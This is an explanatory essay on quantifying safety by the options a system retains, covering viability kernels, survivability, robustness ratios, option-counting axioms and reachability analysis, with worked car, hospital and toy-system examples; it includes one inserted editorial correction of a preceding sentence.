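# Measuring Safety by the Options That Remain: Viable Strategies, Reachable States, Reversibility and Time to React

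## What does it mean to measure safety by the options that remain?

Some safety goals amount to keeping options open. A driver needs room to brake or swerve, and a hospital needs spare beds before admissions surge. Control engineers, traffic researchers and crisis planners turn such goals into numbers by calculating what a system can still do from its current state. These numbers should change earlier than accident statistics, while someone can still act to prevent harm.

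A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a lorry that has stopped 100 metres ahead, five seconds away. If the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, roughly what good tyres manage on dry tarmac, it needs 25 metres to stop, so the driver can wait up to 3.75 seconds before braking. Swerving needs a little less road. If the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 6 metres per second squared, it moves over by 2.5 metres in about 0.9 seconds, so the driver can avoid the lorry by swerving until about 4.1 seconds have passed, provided the next lane is free. For the last 0.9 seconds, a crash is certain even though the car is undamaged and nobody in it is hurt. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. The paper *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually follows whatever trajectory the system takes.

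Some choices remain even then. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a car that meets a truck at a T-junction. Steering round the truck is the easiest manoeuvre, but it needs a wide enough gap and enough time. A controlled drift is harder but fits through a narrower gap. When neither can avoid a collision, a drift can still turn a head-on impact into a glancing one. A measure that only considers whether a collision can be avoided leaves out that last option.

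### The vocabulary

A *state* is a full description, within some model, of the system and its surroundings at one moment. In the car example, it includes the position, speed and heading of the car, the lorry and anyone in the next lane. An *action* is something the driver or controller chooses, such as brake pressure or steering angle. A *strategy*, or policy, is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "brake fully once the gap falls below 40 metres".

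Much of what happens next is outside the driver's control. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates controllable actions from uncontrollable ones, which the environment performs whatever the agent chooses, and compares the two sides to players in a game of chess. Control theorists call the environment's contribution a *disturbance*. A patch of ice is one, and so is a motorcyclist who pulls into the free lane. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) puts the pieces into one line:

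$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)$$

The next state depends on the current state $x_t$, the control input $u_t$ and a disturbance $d_t$, which is unknown but stays within stated bounds.

The *constraint set* contains the acceptable states, here those in which the car touches nothing. Being inside it is a weak kind of safety, because a car 10 metres from the lorry and still at full speed is in an acceptable state but about to leave it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore separates the constraint set from the smaller safe set, which contains the states that a controller can keep acceptable for all time, given the limits of brakes and steering. The largest achievable safe set is the *viability kernel*, which contains every state from which at least one strategy keeps the system inside the constraint set. Adding disturbances makes the test stricter, because a single strategy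 then has to work against every disturbance within the bounds. A state fails this test if the driver could stay safe only by knowing about the ice in advance.

A yes-or-no test gives no warning that the boundary is near, so *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses a graded version. It starts from a margin $\ell$ that turns negative on failure. The value of a state is the lowest margin that occurs along the way when the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

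$$V(x) = \max_{\text{control}} \; \min_{\text{disturbance}} \; \min_{t} \; \ell(x_t)$$

If the value is positive, the controller can stay clear of failure, and if it is negative, an adverse disturbance makes failure unavoidable. In the car example, the margin is the gap to the lorry minus half a metre, and the car can only brake, on a dry road with no disturbances. Immediate full braking from 100 metres leaves a gap of 75 metres, so the value is 74.5. From 40 metres, the value is 14.5. From 20 metres, it is already negative, although the car has not hit anything yet.

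The infinite future in these definitions is often too much to compute, so most practical measures cover the future only up to a limit, called the *horizon*. A short horizon can be very misleading. With a horizon of one second, carrying on at full speed looks acceptable from 30 metres away because the car is still 10 metres short of the lorry after a second, even though no manoeuvre can prevent a collision by then.

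### Five judgements between a goal and a number

Turning "don't crash" into a number like 14.5 takes five steps: naming the harm, defining the constraint set, choosing a model, choosing a quantity, and setting a threshold. Each step requires a decision that cannot be calculated.

Defining the harm is harder than it sounds. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a crash category called "serious injury or worse". The category includes deaths because counting serious injuries alone would make a vehicle look safe if its crashes usually killed people rather than injuring them. Waymo also classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its own car. Counting only passengers' injuries would have been simpler but would have left out pedestrians.

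The constraint set defines which states count as failure. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance for motor racing, a car has failed when it leaves the track or touches another vehicle. On a public road, a driver might well leave the carriageway to avoid a lorry, and a constraint set copied from the racetrack would forbid one of the driver's better options. *Safety with Agency* compares the agreed operating conditions, which include the failure set, to a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. This comparison seems right, because an engineer can compute whether a car will stay on the tarmac, but other people should also help decide whether it must.

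(Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled. It should read: "An engineer can compute whether a car will stay on the tarmac, but whether it must is for other people to settle as well.")

A safety measure can reflect only the conditions and events that its model includes. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25, and the driver's 3.75 seconds shrink to 2.5. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* makes explicit that the assumed bounds on disturbances define the conditions under which a guarantee holds. If the bounds are too wide, almost every state looks unsafe, and if they are too narrow, the guarantee fails when the road ices over. A model can also leave out the relevant event. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) explains that time-to-collision,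 the time until two road users collide if both carry on as they are, works well when one car follows another but poorly at junctions. A model that treats vehicles as moving points rarely puts two of them in the same place at the same instant, so the measure is often infinite there, however close the cars will pass.

Then comes the quantity. The car 40 metres from the lorry has a reading on at least four:

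- How many strategies survive? The driver can brake now, brake half a second from now, or swerve.
- Which states can the car reach? The answer is a region, such as every patch of road that it could occupy two seconds from now.
- Can anyone undo the decision? A driver can reverse a lane change within seconds, while nobody can reverse a death.
- How much time is left? Braking must begin within 0.75 seconds and a swerve within about 1.1, which makes 1.1 seconds the car's time-to-react.

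These measures can disagree. A fast car can usually reach more road in the next two seconds than a slow one, but it has less time before it must brake. A driver who turns into a narrow one-way street may have plenty of time to react but no way to turn back. Ten slightly different ways of braking look like ten options, but they all fail together on ice.

"Survival capacity" has no agreed definition, though it can serve as an umbrella term for how long, or in how many ways, a system can stay inside its constraint set. A claim that one system has more of it than another therefore means little unless it specifies which quantity is being compared. Sifakis uses a similar phrase, "survival conditions", for the resources that keep a machine running, such as energy, memory and physical integrity. A parked car with a flat battery fails to meet those conditions, while the car heading for the lorry meets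 them until the moment of impact. Traffic research has the same difficulty with "criticality", which researchers and industry define ambiguously, according to Westhofen and colleagues.

Last, someone has to choose the value of $V$ at which to act. A threshold of zero leaves no margin for error. A driver who takes one second to react to an alarm travels 20 metres in that time, so an alarm at 25 metres comes too late. An alarm at 80 metres leaves ample room but will mostly annoy drivers who were about to brake anyway. The right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed one, and on who bears the consequences of each.

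### Why not simply count the harm?

Counting deaths requires fewer judgements, but deaths are rare per mile driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was safe.

Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate the chance $R$ of completing one mile without a death is 0.9999999891, and the chance of completing $n$ miles in a row is $R^n$. A clean record becomes persuasive once a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be unlikely to achieve it by luck. For a confidence level $C$ of 95%, that luck must have a probability of only 5%, so

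$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999999891} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The benchmark has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the American road safety regulator, gives the 2025 rate as 1.10.

The required distance depends on the confidence level, which is another threshold that somebody chooses. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. That would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to about 422 million.

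All of these figures assume that nobody dies, and Kalra and Paddock call the result a theoretical lower bound. A single death during the test raises the 95% requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would average about 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of covering that distance with no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

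Counting works for more common harms. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires about 4 million injury-free miles. Deaths remain hard to measure even with a large fleet. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to RAND's minimum. It still gives no separate figure for deaths, because it has too few miles for statistical significance in the areas where it operates. Its totals also combine many versions of the software, since separating them would weaken the statistics further. A record long enough to be convincing therefore includes miles driven by software that is no longer in use.

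In a message headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objects to RAND's framing. Developers know more about a vehicle than its mileage and have grounds for confidence before it drives on public roads, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. This is a fair correction, and it makes the 275 million miles less of an obstacle. It also means relying more on the earlier evidence, which has to come from something other than a count of deaths.

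Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, call the underlying problem the "curse of rarity" and consider it impractical to overcome through sheer mileage, even in simulation. One response is to measure a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the harm and occurs often enough to study. Remaining options are an attractive proxy because they can be measured at every second of driving. Whether these measurements track crashes can only be determined from data.

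However many miles it covers, a death rate can't guide a single decision, because it describes a fleet over years and the driver 40 metres from the lorry has about a second. Liu and colleagues include staying out of other vehicles' blind spots in their idea of safe behaviour. On most days, a car can sit in a blind spot for ten minutes without a crash. During that time it has less room to respond if the other vehicle moves over, and an instrument in the car could measure that loss while there is still time to drop back.

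## How do you count the strategies that keep a system alive?

Counting starts with the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one strategy keeps the system alive forever. The idea comes from viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book. His 1999 lecture notes, *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, distinguish viable sets from invariant ones. A set of states is viable if at least one possible future from each state stays in the set, and invariant if every possible future does. A motorway lane is viable for an attentive driver, but it would be invariant only if the car stayed in the lane however the driver steered.

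### Deleting the doomed states

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show how the kernel is found. Suppose that $x$ has to stay between −3 and 3 and moves in steps:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t, \qquad -1 \le u_t \le 1$$

Left alone, $x$ doubles at every step, and the controller can push it back by at most 1. Balancing a broom on one hand is similar, because the hand can correct a tilt only while it is small.

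From $x = 2.5$, the hardest push gives $2 \times 2.5 - 1 = 4$, which is outside the limit. The same is true of every state beyond 2, so the algorithm deletes them all. With the limit now at 2, the same test removes every state beyond 1.5. The next two rounds lower the limit to 1.25 and then 1.125. Each limit $r$ leads to a new limit of $(r+1)/2$, so after $k$ rounds the limit is $1 + 2/2^k$. The limit converges to 1 and goes no lower, because the hardest push from $x = 1$ gives $2 - 1 = 1$, which keeps the system where it is.

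The kernel therefore runs from −1 to 1, and a system anywhere in the other two thirds of the permitted range will eventually leave that range under any control. For example, a system at $x = 1.1$ is little more than a third of the way to the limit, but even under the best possible control it moves through 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, and is outside at the fifth step.

These rounds never end, and with more complicated sets a computer could not carry out even one of them exactly. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) therefore uses a finite grid of states, on which the algorithm must stop after finitely many rounds. The version in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) deletes pairs of a state and an action. With the whole numbers from −3 to 3 as states and pushes of −1, 0 or 1, there are 21 pairs. Ten of them lead straight out of the permitted range and are deleted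 first. None of the remaining 11 starts at 3 or −3, so the four pairs that lead to those states are deleted next. Now no pair starts at 2 or −2 either, and deleting the two pairs that lead there leaves five, none of which needs to be deleted. These five pairs are a complete set of instructions, which allow any push at 0 and require a full push back toward 0 at 1 or −1.

Stopping the computation early gives a set that is too large. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) calls this intermediate result the viability kernel until time $k$. After three rounds, the set still includes 1.2, where a system survives three steps and fails on the fourth. The grid can add an error in the same direction. Because a step rarely lands exactly on a grid point, the computation allows some slack, and *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* states that its guarantee covers only the dynamics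 extended in this way. In effect, the slack gives the controller slightly more push than the real one has. With a slack of 0.1, the computed kernel can extend to 1.1.

It is safer to underestimate the kernel than to overestimate it. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* also notes that any viable set inside the limits, however small, is part of the kernel. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is one such set, because a full push brings even its end points back to 0. An engineer who trusts only that interval leaves out half the kernel but includes no doomed states.

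### Seventeen ways from the centre, four from the edge

Both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ are in the kernel, although 0 is the better state for any controller. Counting the sequences of pushes that keep the system within its limits shows the difference. Three steps with pushes of −1, 0 or 1 make 27 sequences. From $x = 0$, 17 of them stay within the limits throughout: all nine that begin with no push, four of the nine that begin with −1, and four of the nine that begin with 1. From $x = 1$, only four of the 27 do.

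All four strategies begin with a push of −1. They end at 1, 2, 3 and 3, so three of them have only postponed failure, and only the one that pushes back every time can continue forever. The count of 17 from $x = 0$ has the same flaw, since ten of those strategies end outside the kernel.

A longer horizon makes the numbers stranger:

| Steps ahead | All sequences | Survive from $x = 0$ | Survive from $x = 1$ |
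|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 17 (63%) | 4 (15%) |
| 5 | 243 | 33 (14%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| 10 | 59,049 | 73 (0.12%) | 4 (0.007%) |

Both shares tend to zero, although both states are viable forever. The share is the probability that a controller picking its pushes at random would survive, and nobody controls a system that way. A low share is a good reason to keep random inputs away from the controls, but it is a poor measure of how safe the system is under a competent controller.

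The share also depends on how finely the analyst divides the actions, even if the system's limits and strongest push stay the same. When half pushes are also allowed, 10 of 125 sequences survive from $x = 1$, so the share falls from 15% to 8%. From $x = 0$ the share hardly changes (81 of 125, or 65%).

Some of the trouble comes from counting sequences of pushes when we are interested in the rule that chooses them. There are also 27 rules for the three states in the kernel. Fifteen of them keep the system going forever from $x = 0$, and nine do so from $x = 1$, where the rule must prescribe a full push back but may prescribe anything in the other states. These shares, five ninths and one third, do not shrink as the horizon grows, but they still depend on the list of actions. If half pushes are also available, only one rule in five keeps the system going from $x = 1$.

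We can also separate the two states without counting. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, classify states by how much management they need. A *shelter* is a region where the system stays acceptable without management, which here is the single point $x = 0$. A *glade* is a region from which a controller can steer back to the shelter without leaving the acceptable region. Here it contains every other state strictly between −1 and 1. The two end points are *backwaters*. A controller at $x = 1$ can keep the system acceptable indefinitely but can never return it to the shelter, so it can never stop intervening. Someone planning night shifts may find this more useful than a score of 4 out of 27.

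### Time, luck and size

Survival time is the simplest alternative to a count. Under the best control, the distance between $x$ and 1 doubles at each step, so a system that starts at 1.1 survives four steps and one that starts at 1.01 survives seven. Survival time therefore ranks doomed states by urgency, which the kernel alone cannot do. It cannot rank states inside the kernel, because the system can survive forever from any of them.

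Another approach is to ask how likely a system is to survive a random blow. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, define *survivability* as the share of starting states from which the system stays in the desirable region up to a time $t$:

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{volume of the states that survive until } t}{\text{volume of the desirable region}}$$

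The starting states represent the situations that a large disturbance might leave behind. Survivability depends on the control rule already in place, because no controller searches for the best response. If the system $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$ receives no push, its survivability halves with every step and tends to zero. With a full push back whenever $x$ is beyond 0.5 and a gentler one closer in, $S(3)$ is 42% and the long-run value is one third, which equals the kernel's share of the permitted range.

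Basin stability, an older related measure that Menck and colleagues presented in 2013, is the probability that a system returns to a particular long-run behaviour after a random disturbance, whatever happens on the way. To show what this leaves out, Hellmann and colleagues describe a penguin that skis off a cliff and slides to the finish on its back. The run counts as a success under basin stability but not under survivability. They also give the example of a carbon cycle model in which the land can lose almost all its carbon and later recover, though civilisation would not survive until the recovery. As people take more carbon from the land in this model, survivability falls steadily, while basin stability stays flat until the model approaches a tipping point.

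The two measures also give different results for power grids. Hellmann and colleagues simulated the Scandinavian grid as 236 connected nodes. They disturbed one node at a time, running 300 simulations for each, and checked whether the frequency anywhere left its permitted band. They found no significant correlation between a node's basin stability and its survivability. The permitted band in the main comparison was about twenty times wider than real grids allow, so we can learn little from the figures about actual Scandinavian power stations. But they do show that a network's ability to settle down eventually can be a poor guide to whether it stays within limits in the meantime. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) counts a starting state as stable only if the system both reaches the right long-run behaviour and meets a condition along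 the way.

Both measures assume a single shock, after which the system runs undisturbed. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) covers repeated shocks by requiring a strategy that satisfies the constraints over time with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. Suppose each step of the example also adds or subtracts 0.25 with equal probability. From $x = 0$, a good controller can still keep the system alive with certainty. From $x = 1$, the chance of lasting survival is 50%, because the first shock sends the system either to 1.25, from which it cannot recover even if every later shock is favorable, or to 0.75, where the controller can handle any shocks that follow.

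| | $x = 0$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kernel without shocks | yes | yes | no |
| Three-step sequences that survive | 17 of 27 | 4 of 27 | 2 of 27 |
| Steps survived under the best control | unlimited | unlimited | 4 |
| Chance of surviving for ever with shocks of ±0.25 | 100% | 50% | 30% |

In the last entry, a system that starts at 1.1 is certain to fail without shocks but has a 30% chance of surviving with them, because a lucky shock can carry it back. A planner who insists on surviving the worst case doesn't count on lucky shocks. For that planner, shocks of up to 0.25 shrink the kernel to the interval from −0.75 to 0.75, shocks of up to 0.5 shrink it to half its original size, and anything larger leaves no safe state.

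The size of the kernel describes a design more than a situation. If an engineer doubles the strongest push from 1 to 2, the kernel grows from one third of the permitted range to two thirds, which clearly shows the benefit of the stronger motor. But the fraction depends on the scale used to measure the state. If we use $x^2$ instead of $x$, much as one might record a car's kinetic energy instead of its speed, the original kernel fills only a ninth of the range, even though the same states are safe. Survivability has this problem too, since someone has to decide which disturbances are equally likely.

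### Keeping good end states open

Planners often have a list of possible outcomes and no equation. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, considered companies that expand through a series of investments over many years. The plan that looks best at the start may turn out badly, so they wanted the early investments to leave room for other plans. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives the measure that came out of this work. The robustness of a first commitment $d_i$ is

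$$\text{robustness}(d_i) = \frac{n(S_i)}{n(S)}$$

where $n(S)$ is the number of acceptable options at the planning horizon and $n(S_i)$ is the number of those that remain possible after $d_i$.

Imagine a town that will need a hospital with 300, 400, 500 or 600 beds in ten years' time. Nobody knows which, so all four sizes count as acceptable. The decision tree has three branches:

| First step today | Sizes still possible in ten years | Acceptable | Robustness |
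|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the old building | 200, 300, 400 | 2 | 2/4 |
| Buy a larger site | 400, 500, 600, 700 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Build 600 beds at once | 600 | 1 | 1/4 |

Buying the site scores highest on this ratio. Unlike the share of surviving sequences, the ratio counts only acceptable options in its denominator, so adding unacceptable ones doesn't lower it. It can also be applied to the first push in the numerical example. Seven end states are reachable in three steps from $x = 0$. Doing nothing on the first step keeps all seven reachable, while a push in either direction keeps three.

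The result still depends on how the list's author divides the options. Suppose an architect splits the 300-bed hospital into three floor plans, listed as separate options, so that there are now six acceptable end states. Extending the old building keeps four of them open and scores 67%, while the larger site drops to 50%. This reverses the ranking, even though the town has lost no options and gained none that matter.

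The Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis* recommends calculating the ratio for several futures as well as for one. If the town ages quickly and only 500 or 600 beds will be enough, extending the old building scores zero and the larger site scores 100%. If people move away and only 300 beds make sense, the two scores swap. Showing both pairs of scores is more useful than averaging them because the town can then discuss which future it fears more.

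Rosenhead kept working on the definition, and Wong and Rosenhead (2000) proposed new versions of the score in *A rigorous definition of Robustness Analysis*. Argüden (1982), in *Are Robustness Measures Robust?*, objected more fundamentally to quantifying robustness and then optimising it, though he wanted robust decisions. He argued that planners facing large policy problems cannot perceive all the uncertainties. The three floor plans support his criticism. A ratio like this can prompt discussion, but it becomes much less trustworthy once somebody has a reason to maximise it.

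### Three axioms that force plain counting

Counting options looks crude, but there is a theorem in its favour. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved in 1990 that three reasonable-looking axioms leave no other way to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. In words, the axioms are:

- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none.
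- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Together with transitivity (if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C), these axioms imply that one set offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it has at least as many options.

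The proof starts from the first axiom, which ranks {a} and {b} equally. Adding c to both means {a, c} and {b, c} rank equally, and adding b to {c} and {d} means {b, c} and {b, d} do too. The same steps show that all pairs rank equally. The second axiom ranks {a, b} above {a}. Adding c to both puts {a, b, c} above {a, c}, and so above every pair. Repeating the argument covers sets of any finite size.

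The third axiom lets near-duplicates count as much as distinct options. A driver who can only brake fully and a driver who can only swerve both have no choice, so they are equal. If both gain the option "brake at 99%", under the axiom they remain equal, yet the second driver can now brake or steer, while the first has two almost identical ways to brake, both useless on ice. Ignoring how similar the options are may be acceptable for abstract freedom, but for safety their similarity is the main question. Empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent can influence its future states, avoids part of the difficulty by counting distinguishable outcomes instead of actions.

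In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu count only *essential* options, those whose removal would reduce freedom. One way to identify them is to ask whether an option is the best one under at least one preference that a reasonable person might have. To compare two sets, Puppe and Xu pool the options, find the essential ones in the pool, and count how many of these each set contains. For safety, driving conditions can take the place of preferences. Braking at 99% is not the best response on any road, so it isn't counted, and the driver who can both brake and swerve ranks higher.

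This repair can produce circular rankings. Puppe and Xu show this with six abstract options, which translate easily to a car. Three are fixed brake settings, one each for ice, rain and dry tarmac. Two are swerves, left and right. The sixth is a braking system that adapts to the surface and makes all three fixed settings redundant. The fixed settings beat the swerves by three essential options to two. The swerves beat the adaptive system by two to one. The adaptive system beats the fixed settings by one to nil, since none of them is essential once it is available. No measure that gives each set a single number can reproduce this circle, because numbers always have a consistent order. Puppe and Xu accept that their rule ignores how alike the options are and how much better one is than another. They conclude that a sound ranking needs more information, and they point to other work that measures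 dissimilarity directly.

### Weighing options by what they are worth

Decision analysts define flexibility in terms of value. In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (2013) describe it as the ability to achieve more once missing information arrives. They call an action brittle to the extent that it is expected to fall short of the best choice in hindsight. They prove that the least brittle action is always the one with the highest expected value, because the expected value of the best choice in hindsight is the same for every action. Anyone who has listed all the options, outcomes and probabilities therefore needs no separate score for this kind of flexibility.

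Only uncertainty about the model itself can justify a separate score. Chávez and Shachter address part of this uncertainty by varying the probabilities and checking how quickly an action stops being the best choice. Their method doesn't cover events that nobody thought of. In their example, someone plans a river crossing that can cope with a broken oar and a thunderstorm, and then the boat springs a leak.

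A blunter method appears in Shachter and Mandelbaum (2013), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*. It magnifies the uncertainty that the model already contains and watches which plan holds its value. For a plan whose payoff follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the value to a cautious decision-maker is

$$\text{value}(k) = \mu - \frac{k\,r\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $r$ is the decision-maker's aversion to risk and $k$ is the magnification. Take $r = 0.5$. A bold plan with mean 10 and variance 8 is worth 8 at face value ($k = 1$), ahead of a steady plan with mean 8 and variance 2, which is worth 7.5. At $k = 2$ the bold plan is worth 6 and the steady one 7. The steady plan stays ahead from there on, so Shachter and Mandelbaum call it more flexible.

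For plans whose losses have a limit, raising $k$ moves the value towards the worst possible outcome. The worst-case margin $V$ used for the car and the lorry is close to one end of this scale, and ordinary expected value is at the other. Extra options never reduce the score, and worthless duplicates do not raise it. Rosenhead's ratio fails on both points. The larger site lost a quarter of the total score when the architect split an option that the site did not include. The drawback of the value-based method is that somebody has to assign a value to every outcome. This is routine for factories, but when deaths are possible, many people would rather set a limit that no plan may cross, which leads back to the constraint set and its kernel.

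### The cost of finding the kernel

The state in the example is a single number. A car's state needs at least four, two for position and one each for speed and heading. With 100 grid points per number, that is 100 million states, and a second car raises the total to $10^{16}$. A computer checking a billion states a second would need about four months for a single round of deletions. Even though the climate model of Kittel and colleagues has only three numbers (carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy), they had to rescale the variables and the speed of time to make the grid algorithm work. An epidemic model with several age groups, where the kernel contains the outbreaks that hospitals can still absorb, has the same problem.

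By 2014, several methods could approximate the kernel without a grid, but each had a weakness. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) reviews methods that fit simple shapes to the kernel. A single ellipsoid gives a crude fit. Chains of ellipsoids lose accuracy quickly as the horizon grows. With polynomial boundaries, a more complex formula does not always reduce the error.

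Newer methods often train a neural network to estimate $V$ from sampled states, without a grid. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies this to world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop. A learned $V$ can handle far more dimensions than a grid, but it lacks the guarantee. An error of 0.1 is harmless in the middle of the kernel, but at the edge it makes the doomed state 1.1 look safe.

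Random sampling provides a check. Its error depends on the number of simulations and the share that survive, regardless of the number of dimensions. A state belongs to the viability kernel if at least one strategy works there, so an engineer can get an underestimate of the kernel's size by testing any decent controller from random starts. Hellmann and colleagues considered sampling impossible for viability because whether a state belongs to the kernel depends on the best possible control, which may not be known, but an underestimate doesn't require knowing it. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to road miles, about 3,000 random starts without a failure put the failing share below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

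The simulation has to run long enough, since a start at 1.1 passes any four-step test. Kittel and colleagues decide when to stop by using the *capture basin*, the set of states from which a system can reach a given target. If the target is itself viable and the system stays within its limits on the way, every state in the basin belongs to the kernel. So the engineer picks a small target known to be safe, such as a car standing still off the road, and runs each simulation until the system reaches it. With the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 as the target, a start at 0.9 arrives after three steps and one at 0.99 after six. A start at exactly 1 never arrives, so the test leaves it out even though it is viable.

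## Is a larger set of reachable states safer?

A car's *forward reachable set* contains the states it can reach from its present one within a given time. A *backward reachable set* contains the states that lead to a chosen target. An engineer computes one with a crash as the target to find out whether the crash is still avoidable. The capture basin is also a backward reachable set, with a place of safety as its target.

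The forward and backward sets can give opposite impressions of the same moment. When the car doing 20 metres per second is 40 metres from the lorry, a driver who doesn't accelerate can be anywhere from 24 to 40 metres further on after two seconds. At 40 metres the car reaches the lorry, so the forward set contains a crash, although the driver can easily avoid it. The backward set of the crash contains every combination of speed and distance from which full braking comes too late. It extends 6 metres from the lorry at 10 metres per second, 25 metres at 20 and 56 metres at 30, so the car is outside it.

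*Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) shows when the choice between the two directions matters. Either direction gives the right answer if a system must be safe under every possible control input. If the question is whether well-chosen inputs can keep the system safe, only the *backward reach tube* always gives the right answer. This tube contains the states that lead to the target at any time up to the horizon, whereas a set, in Mitchell's stricter sense, covers one exact time.

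An analyst who checks reachable states one moment at a time can miss an unavoidable disaster. Suppose a river carries a boat downstream at 2 metres per second, and the engine can add or subtract 1 metre per second. Rapids 10 metres long begin 20 metres ahead. The boat can't stop, so it will go through them. With the engine pushing forwards, it will be in the rapids from about 7 to 10 seconds from now, and with the engine in reverse, from 20 to 30 seconds. At every moment, at least one of these engine settings would put the boat outside the rapids, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the boat can avoid them.

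### What the sign of the value function means

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a way to calculate the backward tube when another driver, or the weather, may work against the controller. It finds the value $V$, the lowest safety margin that occurs along the way, by starting at the horizon and working backwards. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, write the calculation for two cars, A and B, as

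$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Big\{0,\; \max_{u_A}\,\min_{u_B}\, \nabla V^{\top} f(z,u_A,u_B)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(z,0)=\ell(z)$$

Here $z$ is the joint state of both cars, $f$ describes how it changes, and $t$ runs backwards from 0. With no time left, the value is the current margin $\ell$. The inner term is the rate at which the value changes as the cars move, when A picks the safest control and B responds with the most dangerous one. If that rate is negative, looking further ahead lowers the value. The minimum replaces a positive rate with zero, because a wide gap later doesn't cancel an earlier collision.

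For the car and the lorry, with the margin again set at the gap minus half a metre and full braking from the start, the value changes with the horizon like this:

| Horizon | Value from 40 metres | Value from 20 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 19.5 |
| 1 second | 23.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 seconds | 15.5 | −4.5 |
| Unlimited | 14.5 | −5.5 |

The backward tube is the set of states with negative values, where even the best control ends in failure. The value at 20 metres turns negative once the horizon passes about 1.3 seconds. With an unlimited horizon, the value is zero at 25.5 metres, which is the stopping distance plus the half metre.

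Some versions of the reachability test assume no disturbance. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) treats a value of zero or more as proof that some control keeps the whole trajectory safe. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) includes a disturbance and counts a state as unsafe if the disturbance can force a failure despite the best available control. A car 30 metres from the lorry can pass the first test because it can stop on a dry road, but fail the second because a wet patch might halve its braking.

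Assumptions about other drivers matter just as much. Leung and colleagues show that several existing safety rules, including some from industry, are versions of this one equation that differ in what each driver may do. Suppose two cars travel 10 metres apart at 20 metres per second, and both can brake equally hard but cannot speed up. If both hold their speed, they never touch. If the leader brakes hard and the follower matches it instantly, the gap stays at 10 metres, so the state is safe under the worst-case game. It is unsafe under a rule that forbids any overlap between the two forward sets, because after two seconds the leader could have covered only 24 metres and the follower 40. That rule in effect assumes that both drivers are trying to crash. A follower who takes a second to react needs a gap of at least 20 metres, so the worst-case game underestimates the gap that human drivers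 need.

Leung and colleagues also use these limits to represent responsibility. In their motorway example, one car merges into a lane where another is travelling fast. They restrict how hard the car in the lane can steer or accelerate, on the grounds that it shouldn't have to do half the work of avoiding a collision. This substantially changes the unsafe region. The equation doesn't determine who should give way, so anyone who computes an unsafe region has to make that judgment when setting the limits.

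### Caution in one direction is recklessness in the other

Engineers rarely have exact sets, so they have to choose whether to overestimate or underestimate them. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) slightly overestimate the set of states that can't avoid a hazard and slightly underestimate the set of states that a controller can steer into a goal.

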